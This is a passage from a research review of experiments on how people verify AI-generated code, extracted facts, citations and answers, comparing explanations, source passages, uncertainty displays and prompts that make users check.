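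Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed eight AI-written analyses of a TV company's sales to ten marketing and sales professionals who could not read the code. Participants saw a plain-language account of the method and the results. Virk and Liu had corrected this account by hand where it did not match the code. Each task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants also had to restate the method in their own words, and the three who were best at finding flaws earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment.

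No flaw was obvious to all ten people, and some serious ones went unnoticed. For example, when the AI looked for ways to increase sales, it considered only spending levels the company had tried before, and nobody objected. Most people also missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, although seasonal demand is basic marketing knowledge. The group noticed explicit errors more often than omissions.

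Virk and Liu then gave 18 other people new answers to the same tasks, with the method divided into clear steps. The steps substantially improved detection of only one flaw. The AI was supposed to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people who saw the steps noticed this, compared with five of ten in the first survey.

Some answers also showed two alternatives for each step, to prompt people to question the AI's choices. Only four of the nine people who saw this version found the pricing flaw. On four of the other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, but most of those flaws were unrelated to the alternatives. The alternatives were often too technical for people to judge. The groups were too small to show whether alternatives help, but the pricing result suggests that extra material can distract people from a simple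 flaw.

### When the request leaves something out

Virk and Liu's participants had accurate descriptions, so translating the code better would not have prevented their failures. In the New Orleans task, an accurate description of what the program did was enough, because participants knew they wanted wins and could see that the program had counted games hosted in the city. But Dev's employer would have to read a correct description of the payroll program and remember a rule that the description doesn't mention.

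The test of GAM had a small version of this problem. A few participants misread a task, for instance by treating 1970 differently from how the task was meant when selecting houses by year built. Liu and colleagues counted these attempts as successes because the system had done what the participants meant. That is fair in a study of whether people can communicate with the system, but in ordinary use the steps would match the user's misunderstanding, so checking them wouldn't reveal it.

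A system can try to catch missing requirements by asking questions before it starts. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) studied a Plan Mode for Excel that asks clarifying questions and then proposes a plan of up to seven steps. The user can edit the plan or run only part of it. Twenty-four spreadsheet users each did two similar tasks, one with Plan Mode and one without it. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a film from a large table.

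Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, but they stated about as many distinct requirements with Plan Mode (6.5 on average) as without it (6.4), and the finished workbooks had similar features. With Plan Mode, people stated more of their requirements before the agent edited the sheet and fewer after seeing the result. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been asking about things users would have mentioned anyway.

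Most participants preferred Plan Mode, and 14 praised the ability to edit the plan, but only 10 changed the first plan in any way and only two edited it directly. Kumar and colleagues compare this with a 2024 study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, whose tools for steering AI-assisted data analysis made people feel more in control but did not improve their performance. Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether the workbooks contained errors. Questions from the agent can still help. A question about overtime would have corrected Dev's pay, but only if the agent had asked it. Microsoft has since added Plan Mode to its Copilot assistant in Excel.

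Another approach is for the AI to state the assumptions behind its result. *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell* (Husain, 2026) describes a design for agents that answer business questions, drawn from Husain's work advising companies on AI products. A manager who asks for a product's net revenue last quarter and gets only a number has to redo the analysis to check it. Husain's alternative copies the checks he makes as a data scientist. He compares a figure with a trusted report, confirms its definition, looks at a related figure such as units sold, and breaks the total down by region or period to look for anything odd.

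In his design, the agent gives a short answer in the chat and links it to a notebook, a document that combines text with code the reader can run. The notebook opens with the agent's assumptions, such as whether net revenue excludes returns, and gives the source of each definition. It then shows the queries, their results and a breakdown of the total. It ends with a list of what the agent could not verify, each with code for the user to run. A user who cannot read the queries can still check the definitions and compare the breakdown with what they know about the business.

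For the café, such a notebook might open with "every shift ends on the day it starts" and "all hours are paid at the same rate". The manager could correct both Carla's and Dev's pay after reading those two sentences. This is the only design here that could show the manager the missing overtime rule without anyone asking a question, but it is a practitioner's sketch, and Husain reports no test of whether it helps users catch more errors. It also depends on the agent recognising its own assumptions. If the agent never considered overtime, the list would not mention it, and the manager would have no new reason to check Dev's pay.

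## Checking extracted facts against their source

When an AI tool copies facts out of a document, the user can check them against that document, whereas the café manager had no document that listed the right pay for each shift. Researchers use such tools to fill in tables with details such as the location and main finding of every study in a review, and law firms use them to pull details from very large sets of files. Reading the documents to check every cell would use up much of the time the tool saved, so many tools show supporting information beside each answer. Elicit, a tool for reviewing research, shows passages from the paper that match the answer, while AI search engines often link to the whole page. Developers can also have a language model explain why the answer is right.

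### The same answers with different support

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared these kinds of support in an experiment with 162 members of the public in the United States who take part in online studies for pay. Participants reviewed AI-generated tables of facts from three news articles, each about efforts to protect a threatened animal. Each table had five answers: where the study took place, what digital technology the scientists used, what threatens the animal, the main finding, and the recommended actions. Participants marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

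Irons and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 54:

- One group had the full article as a PDF, which they could scroll through and search.
- Another had three paragraphs from the article. A standard search formula called BM25 picked the paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer and the name of its field, such as "Main finding".
- The last group had an explanation, written by a language model, of how the answer fitted the article.

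People who had the paragraphs or the explanation could not open the article.

One article described an attempt to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse, by leaving carrion out for the predators that raid its nests. In the correct version of the main finding, this cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong version gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. Both are plausible, so the reader has to look at the evidence to tell which is correct.

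The first three rows of this table give the measured results. The last two are estimates calculated from them.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
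| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Both shorter kinds of support saved a significant amount of time. The times cover only judgements that participants got right. The small differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and all three groups were about equally confident. On those results alone, the explanation looks like the best choice, since participants who used it were the fastest and only slightly less accurate.

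### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Overall accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. The acceptance rate makes it possible to separate them. Let w be the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and R the share of all answers that were both right and accepted. With 30% of the answers wrong,

acceptance = R + 0.3 × w

accuracy = R + 0.3 × (1 − w)

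Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

w = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%. The figures are approximate because the 30% was an average, but Irons and colleagues also compared the groups on the wrong answers alone. The explanation group did significantly worse on these than either other group, and the differences were large.

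In a table of 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, the explanation group would accept about 18 wrong answers and reject one right one. The passage group would accept six wrong answers and reject 11 right ones, and the full-article group would accept eight and reject six. For someone compiling a research review, rejecting a right answer means looking it up again, whereas accepting a wrong one puts a false figure in the review.

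Irons and colleagues treat 70% as the appropriate acceptance rate, because 70% of the answers were right. The full-article group accepted 71.5% of the answers, but they still accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones. Their overall rate was close to 70% because they also rejected a similar number of right answers.

Overall accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people judged right and wrong answers as well as they did in this experiment, but only 5% of the answers were wrong. The explanation group would be right about 95% of the time, the full-article group 90% and the passage group 84%. Explanations would seem clearly best, but a person who accepted every answer without checking would also score 95%. If half the answers were wrong, the explanation group would fall to 69%, and the other two groups would both score about 82%.

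The explanations also increased people's trust in the AI that had extracted the answers. People with explanations rated their trust in it at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article and 4.3 for people with passages. Yet they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, but this correlation doesn't show which came first. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted more answers because of the explanations and then concluded that the AI was accurate.

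The way the experiment produced its explanations probably made the problem worse. The same language model wrote the answers and the explanations, and it was instructed to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes objected anyway, and Irons and colleagues kept those objections. But they had told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped people catch more of them.

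The errors were also artificial. All 15 original answers were correct, so Irons and colleagues had the model write plausible wrong ones. Some were easy to rule out with the article open, such as "Alberta, Canada" as the location of the Scottish study. A real extraction error, such as a correct figure attached to the wrong year, could be harder to spot. The participants had little stake in the quality of the table. Professional curators might read more carefully and be less willing to accept an explanation.

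### When an explanation lets someone check

Explanations often fail to help people decide whether to accept an AI's answer. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws its route, they can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route themselves.

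The same form of explanation can be enough to check one answer but not another. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace. That sentence is enough to confirm the answer. Now suppose an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. Even if those phrases are why the AI chose the label, the reviewer could still call the film terrible at the end, so the reader would have to read the rest of the review to check the label.

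Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In most of them, the explanation showed which features had influenced the AI, for instance in predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation in only five cases, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 cases, but in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, so the table isn't an independent test of their theory.

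Their argument fits the CSIRO results well. A paragraph from the capercaillie article that gives the fall from 53% to 22% lets the reader check the claim, as the sentence about Einstein does. An explanation that paraphrases the article does not, because the reader has to trust the paraphrase. Participants who doubted an explanation had nothing to compare it with.

The maze also helps to explain why people given passages rejected so many right answers. If the AI's route hits a wall, that route is wrong, but there may be another way out. Similarly, three paragraphs that don't mention predator sightings don't prove that the article never mentions them, since the search may have picked the wrong paragraphs. A passage can confirm an answer quickly, but it often can't rule one out. Irons and colleagues speculate that when the passages didn't settle the question, people preferred to reject the answer.

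This difficulty should be greater for answers that combine several parts of a text. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits in which the AI says which exit is nearest. They predict that drawing the route to that exit won't help much, because the person needs to see the routes to all three. Similarly, someone checking a list of threats to an animal can use a passage to confirm that each threat is real, but not that the list is complete. It is also hard to confirm from a passage that a finding is the main one.

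Irons and colleagues compared simple answers (the location and the technology) with synthesised ones (the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions). For simple answers, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For synthesised answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Differences in acceptance were also larger for synthesised answers, which people accepted most often with explanations and least often with passages. These comparisons were exploratory and covered only two or three fields of each type, so they need repeating before anyone bases a rule on them.

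### Cheap to read and cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful about explanations than most earlier research. They start from the earlier model's trade-off between effort and benefit. In many experiments, working through the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation gave people no more reason to check. If an explanation makes checking easy enough, people should check more and accept fewer wrong answers. Their experiments with mazes supported this prediction.

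The two accounts are compatible. Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree. They expect that drawing even 90% of the route through a maze would save enough effort to help. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the person must think the check is worth doing.

The CSIRO results seem to contradict them only if we treat a quick decision as a quick check. People decided fastest with explanations, but they also accepted the most wrong answers. They caught only about 40% of the errors, compared with about 74% with the full article. Passages also saved time, and people who used them still caught about 81% of the errors.

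### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An earlier experiment found much the same pattern with a different task and an older model. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged claims such as "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons" as true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. With no help, participants were right 59% of the time. Ten paragraphs from Wikipedia raised this to 73%, and an explanation by ChatGPT raised it to 74%. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the paragraphs.

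Si and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on whether ChatGPT had judged a claim correctly. When it had, people were right 87% of the time with explanations and 79% with paragraphs. When it had not, they were right 54% of the time with paragraphs but only 35% with explanations, which was worse than the 49% they managed with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones. Many said that the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

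That study used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But the finding is about how people respond when an explanation is wrong, and a better model may write more persuasive explanations when it does make a mistake.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied which part of an AI's help misleads people. They asked paid raters to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The raters could search the web, and most also had help from an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim, and gives a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the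 time.

Raters did best when they saw the search results and quotations without the AI fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters with no help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the verdict was right, at 84% to 86%. But when the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, even though the interface warned in several places that the output could be misleading. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Quotations seem to have helped because raters drew their own conclusions from them.

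Quotations alone are not always best. Jain and colleagues chose those 280 sentences because they were difficult for the AI, and some other kinds of help did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. Across all 1,918 sentences in the study, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and unaided raters 75.1%, so a rater who followed the AI's verdict would usually have done well.

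The benefit also disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set rose to 82.7%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Seeing the full output, including the verdict and confidence score, now made raters significantly less accurate than they were working alone. Irons and colleagues tested people once, for about 17 minutes, so their experiment can't show whether passages would still help someone who checks extracted facts every day.

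Si and colleagues tried showing people both sides, having ChatGPT argue that each claim was true and also that it was false. This reduced overreliance, but people were no more accurate overall than with Wikipedia paragraphs. In the Neptune example, ChatGPT argued against the claim by stating that 14 moons contradicts "more than 13 moons". Jain and colleagues also showed raters opposing arguments, but the raters did no better than with no help. They point out that their model wasn't trained to argue both sides and that the arguments gave raters twice as much text to read as the next longest kind of help.

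### What a citation proves

AI search engines usually support an answer with citations, which are links to web pages. A citation proves very little until someone opens it, because the page may not exist or may not support the claim. The page may also support the claim only under a condition that the answer left out, as in the search about twins, or the page itself may be wrong. A reader who finds the right passage can rule out the first two problems, but may need to read further to notice the others.

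Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what citations do for people who have the option of opening them. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI's answer accompanied each question, and half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. This is how often people agreed with the AI:

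| | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI's answer wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers is high in every column partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

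Some explanations contradicted themselves, which was a clue that the answer was wrong. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which put the share at roughly half. People still accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it didn't. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such a contradiction, so looking for one would not have exposed the other nine.

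Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one for every question that had links. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who opened a link also spent about a minute longer on the question. They may have been more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

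Even after opening a link, people usually kept the wrong answer, although the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. One reason may be the work involved in checking. In one version of the Brazil question, the links led to two pages about Brazil and one about South America. To check the answer, a reader had to find a number on each of two pages and compare them. Readers given links to whole pages have to do the same searching that slowed readers of the full article in the CSIRO experiment.

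### Unsupported claims and unopened links

Citations in ordinary use are less reliable than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined AI search engines and deep research agents, which carry out many searches and write a long report. Between 40% and 80% of the citations were accurate, depending on the system, and the systems made many statements that none of their listed sources supported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These tests used different questions and scoring rules, so they can't show whether citations are improving.

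Even at the highest of these figures, a long answer still needs a good deal of checking. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers from four AI search engines to questions about politics, health and the environment. Answers with in-text citations had nine on average. If each citation independently had a 94% chance of being accurate, the chance that all nine were accurate would be about 57%. At 78%, the chance would be 11%. Errors probably tend to occur together in the same answer, which would make these chances somewhat higher.

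Few people open the sources that an AI answer cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses what a panel of users did after a Google search. When the results page included an AI-written answer, people clicked on one of its cited sources in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when the page had no AI answer. Some of these people will have needed no check, because little depended on the answer or they already half knew it, but the figures suggest that most citations reassure readers who never look at them.

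Experiments can easily give a more favourable picture. Kim and colleagues' participants opened a link in 26% of the cases where they could. The figure was 64% in a smaller study of 16 people who thought aloud as they worked. Irons and colleagues excluded any article for which a participant had hardly used the support, so their results describe people who did use it.

Using a checking tool also doesn't guarantee an independent check. *The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but overreliance persisted. Some asked the chatbot that had given them the answer to confirm it, like the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its court cases were real.

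### Putting the passage beside the claim

A designer can remove most of the searching by showing the relevant passage next to each claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly proposes that deep research agents link each important claim in a report to the specific evidence for it and show where sources contradict one another. It also argues that checking has to take little effort, or nobody could do it for a whole report. The paper does not test this proposal on readers.

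The passage should be an exact quotation. In Jain and colleagues' interface, a program made sure that every quotation appeared word for word on the web page, so raters didn't have to check for invented quotes. They still had to decide whether the quotation was relevant and the page trustworthy. To judge trustworthiness, people need to know the source. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants saw a claim, an AI's verdict and its stated certainty, and could click to open two pieces of evidence. The interface deliberately left out the names of the sources, but participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were.

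An explanation beside the passage can draw attention away from it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes that study's results, reports that people used the evidence less when they also had an explanation, though they turned to the evidence if the explanation seemed weak or faulty. Si and colleagues found that people were no more accurate with both ChatGPT's explanation and the Wikipedia paragraphs than with the paragraphs alone. Kim and colleagues suggest placing the sources above the explanation so that people see them first, but did not test this.

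Retrieval can also miss evidence. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten retrieved paragraphs contained all the evidence needed to judge a claim only 81.5% of the time. A tool that shows passages should therefore also open the full document at the place they came from. Irons and colleagues suggest letting users choose among several kinds of support. Someone could then confirm a location from a single paragraph and go to the article for a longer answer. For a list of threats to the capercaillie, the tool could show a passage beside each threat. The reader could confirm each one quickly, but would still need the article to see whether the tool had left any out.

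## Marking doubtful passages and prompting users to check

Even when every claim has a passage beside it, someone has to read all the passages. An uncertainty display could help them decide where to start by using a number, phrase or highlight to show how likely the system, or part of its output, is to be wrong. Other designs make users stop and look at the evidence, or at their own use of the AI, before they accept what it wrote, but don't point to particular claims.

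### Three ways to estimate uncertainty

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, so the simplest estimate of uncertainty uses the probability of the token it chose. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, average the logarithms of these probabilities over the parts of a word, convert the average back to a probability and subtract it from 1. Suppose a model builds the word "uncertainty" from "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. The word's uncertainty is then

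1 − (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9)^(1/3) ≈ 31%

This score measures how predictable the word was, not how likely the claim is to be true. In the invented sentence "Most bats are nocturnal creatures, and all bats are blind," the word "creatures" might have a probability of only 20%, because the model could just as well have written "animals" or "mammals". "Blind" might have a probability of 90%, because people often repeat that myth. A display that highlights improbable words would mark the harmless word "creatures" and leave "blind" unmarked, although bats can see.

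A second method is to ask the model how confident it is. The question can be about the claim instead of the wording, but models often express high confidence even when they are wrong. A third method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning, so that swapping "animals" for "creatures" makes no difference. But if the model repeats a myth about bats every time, the display won't mark it as doubtful.

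The model from the start of the report shows how much the benefit of marking depends on a good estimate of which outputs contain errors. It assumes that one output in ten contains an error, a five-minute check catches 80% of errors, and an undetected error takes two hours to repair. Someone who checks everything saves 4.6 minutes per output, after subtracting the time spent checking. If a display marks one output in five, and those outputs contain 60% of the errors, a user who checks only the marked outputs saves about 4.8 minutes per output and does a fifth of the checking. If the marks are random, the marked outputs contain only 20% of the errors, and the saving drops to 0.9 minutes. A bad display can therefore do harm if people treat unmarked outputs as safe.

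### Marks on answers, steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it matters how finely a display divides an answer. Their results cover 192 people in the United States who had used language models and did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI, which was wrong on four of them. Participants could open links in the AI's answer or search Google inside the study's interface.

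Everyone saw the same answers, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but the display depended on which of four groups they were in:

- One group saw no uncertainty display.
- Another saw a red bar showing a single percentage for the whole answer, based on the model's own estimate.
- The step-level group saw a diagram with the main claim in one box and the arguments for and against it in others. Each box had its own percentage, again based on the model's estimates.
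- The word-level group saw the text with improbable words shaded in red. They could point at a word to see its score, or raise the threshold so that fewer words were shaded.

| | No display | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
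| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Final answers that were right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Word-level marks significantly increased agreement with the AI, by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Whole-answer and step-level displays made people less confident in their own answers, but didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the AI.

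People with the step-level display also did less checking outside the AI's answer. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people with no display, and they opened links less often. The paper's figures for link clicks are inconsistent, so only the direction is reliable. People with the display were also more likely to say they had based their final answer on the AI's.

Villavicencio and colleagues see this as a risk, because people may treat the diagram as a substitute for independent checking. Their figures also fit a more favorable interpretation. With the step-level display, people searched on about one in six questions when the AI was right and about one in three when it was wrong, which is close to the overall rate for people with no display. Most of the searches they skipped were therefore on questions where the AI was right, and they accepted no more wrong answers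 than people with no display. However, they did not finish significantly faster.

More checking might not have helped. One participant reported that they had carefully checked the answers by web search and were very confident in the result, but they got only half the questions right. The questions were hard for people without medical training, and a search helps only if the person can understand the results.

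### What the comparison can't separate

The three displays differed in how finely they divided the answer and in how they calculated and showed confidence. The word-level display shaded text using token probabilities, while the other two showed the model's stated confidence, one with a bar and the other with a diagram. If word-level marks made people agree more, the cause could be the size of the marked units, the way the scores were calculated, or the look of the shaded text.

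The step-level display's diagram also set out the arguments for and against the answer, so people may have searched less because they found those arguments convincing, regardless of the percentages. A version of the diagram without percentages would have helped to settle this, but the experiment didn't include one.

Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design by saying that each level needs its own estimation method in practice, and that forcing all three into one format would artificially worsen some of them. That is a good reason to compare the displays as complete products, but it doesn't support the broader claim that the level of detail caused the differences.

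They also chose not to correct the model's overconfidence, to test the kind of estimates that current systems might show. Better estimates could give different results. The experiment compared three displays on many outcomes, so one or two of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A system can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, an experiment with 404 people. As in the citation study described earlier, it used eight hard medical questions and an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group saw ordinary answers. For two other groups, half the answers began with doubt, expressed either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI and could use any other source.

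When the AI gave ordinary answers, people agreed with it 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. When it expressed doubt in the first person, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%, both statistically significant changes. Further analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Doubt expressed in general phrases had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. People with no AI got 74.2% right, so the first-person phrases did little more than undo the harm of using a system that was wrong half the time.

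Kim and colleagues assigned the phrases at random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on answers without the phrase (73.6%) as on answers with it (75.7%). The phrase seems to have made them more careful in general, which was useful when half the answers were wrong. If a system were right 95% of the time, nearly all random expressions of doubt would fall on right answers and could lead people to rely on the system too little.

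Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an AI's answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's". A designer might use the last two interchangeably. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with 73% of the answers that began with first-person doubt. Those answers also gave details and sources, so readers had more than the opening phrase to judge them by.

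### Highlighting code that probably needs editing

The weakness of token probabilities is easy to see in program code. When a model has to name a new variable, many names are equally good, so whichever it picks will have a low probability. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, therefore tried instead to predict which tokens a programmer would have to change.

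To make the predictions, the researchers asked nine programmers to correct AI-written solutions to short Python exercises, with six people working on each exercise. They then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. For comparison, they made a version that highlighted about as much code but chose the tokens with the lowest probabilities.

Thirty other programmers, all at one large technology company, then each corrected three of these solutions, one with each kind of highlight and one with none. They had ten minutes per solution. On average, they took 8.6 minutes with the edit-based highlights, 9.6 with the probability-based ones and 9.3 with none. Only the difference between the two kinds of highlight was clearly significant. Their programs passed 50% of the tests with edit-based highlights, 30% with probability-based highlights and 38% with none, but these differences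 could be due to chance.

The edit-based highlights directed people's attention. Programmers kept 35% of the tokens these highlights marked, compared with 54% of the same tokens without highlighting. Probability-based highlights hardly changed what people edited. They often fell on correct code, and one participant called them noise and ignored them.

This was close to the best possible case for edit-based highlighting, because the predictions came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code. It could learn from records of what programmers change, but those records contain only the mistakes that people notice, so the tool would learn not to mark mistakes that everyone misses.

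Highlights also can't mark missing code. One exercise was to convert a number to base 7, and the AI's solution added an unwanted zero to every result. The edit-based version highlighted the zero, and deleting it was enough to pass all the provided tests. But the solution also lacked code for one special case, so there was nothing to highlight. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted a program with this fault, as did three of ten with probability-based highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with edit-based highlights submitted it soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average. The groups were too small to show whether the highlights made people stop looking, but that would be a natural response. One participant said of unmarked code, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted."

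The same assumption could explain why word-level marks increased agreement in the medical experiment. If most of an answer has no shading, a reader may take the plain text as approved. Neither study tested this. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting marks in the margin where something may be missing, but the system would first have to detect a possible omission. In the café's payroll program, the code would have no natural place to mark the overtime rule that the manager forgot to mention.

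Nearly all the programmers disliked seeing uncertainty as exact percentages, and a single score for the whole program didn't help them find the error. Many wanted to know why the system was uncertain, since they couldn't tell from a highlight whether to delete the code, change it or add to it.

### Making people stop before they accept

People can ignore a mark, so some designers add cognitive forcing functions, which are interruptions meant to make people think for themselves before accepting an answer. An interface might delay the AI's answer, ask for the user's own answer first, or show the AI's suggestion only when the user asks for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in 2021. According to Welzel and Vincent's summary in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), these designs reduced overreliance but often lowered usability and satisfaction.

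A delay gives people time to think but nothing in particular to think about. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, try to fill the time with evidence. Their system, VArify, helps food scientists check answers drawn from a database of facts that software has extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. The database stores each fact as a link, for instance from a food to a chemical it contains. VArify works as follows:

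1. The user asks a question, and the system looks up relevant links.
2. Before giving its answer, it shows a short summary of what it found and a diagram that connects diseases to chemicals and chemicals to foods.
3. The user ticks a box to confirm that they have reviewed the evidence, and the answer appears.
4. The user can open the sentence from the original paper behind a link, remove bad evidence, correct how the system interpreted a term, and ask for a new answer.

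Lee and colleagues chose this order after watching five graduate students use a plainer version. That version showed the answer beside tables of evidence, and the researchers had planted errors in it. The students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for matching terms, and some accepted the answer after checking only a few rows.

Six food scientists then used VArify for an hour each, this time without planted errors. One noticed that few foods seemed to be linked to heart disease and found that the system had looked up "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. The same person doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound in turmeric. The source described researchers injecting curcumin into blueberries.

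These are real errors, and a reader who saw only the answer would have struggled to trace either. But both discoveries started when an expert noticed something that looked wrong. Lee and colleagues point out that if the system fails to retrieve a fact and the user doesn't know it either, nothing on the screen will show that it is missing. The summary shown before the answer can also mislead, because a language model writes it and may leave out some of the evidence.

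The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether seeing the evidence first helps people catch more errors. Lee and colleagues don't claim that VArify reduces overreliance. One participant found the delayed answer confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box they had to tick.

### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

Welzel and Vincent study whether a text still expresses its writer's own thinking, which is a different kind of fit. In their main experiment, 47 people wrote about a short story, once with an AI's suggestion and once without. People's writing became measurably closer to the suggestion in wording, structure and sentiment when it was a complete answer to an analytical question. When the suggestion was a list of points for a creative task, only the sentiment moved significantly closer.

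They then built an editor where writers paste in any AI text they have used. Bars beside the draft show how similar it is to that text and update as the writer types. The editor prompts writers to reflect but never stops them from continuing.

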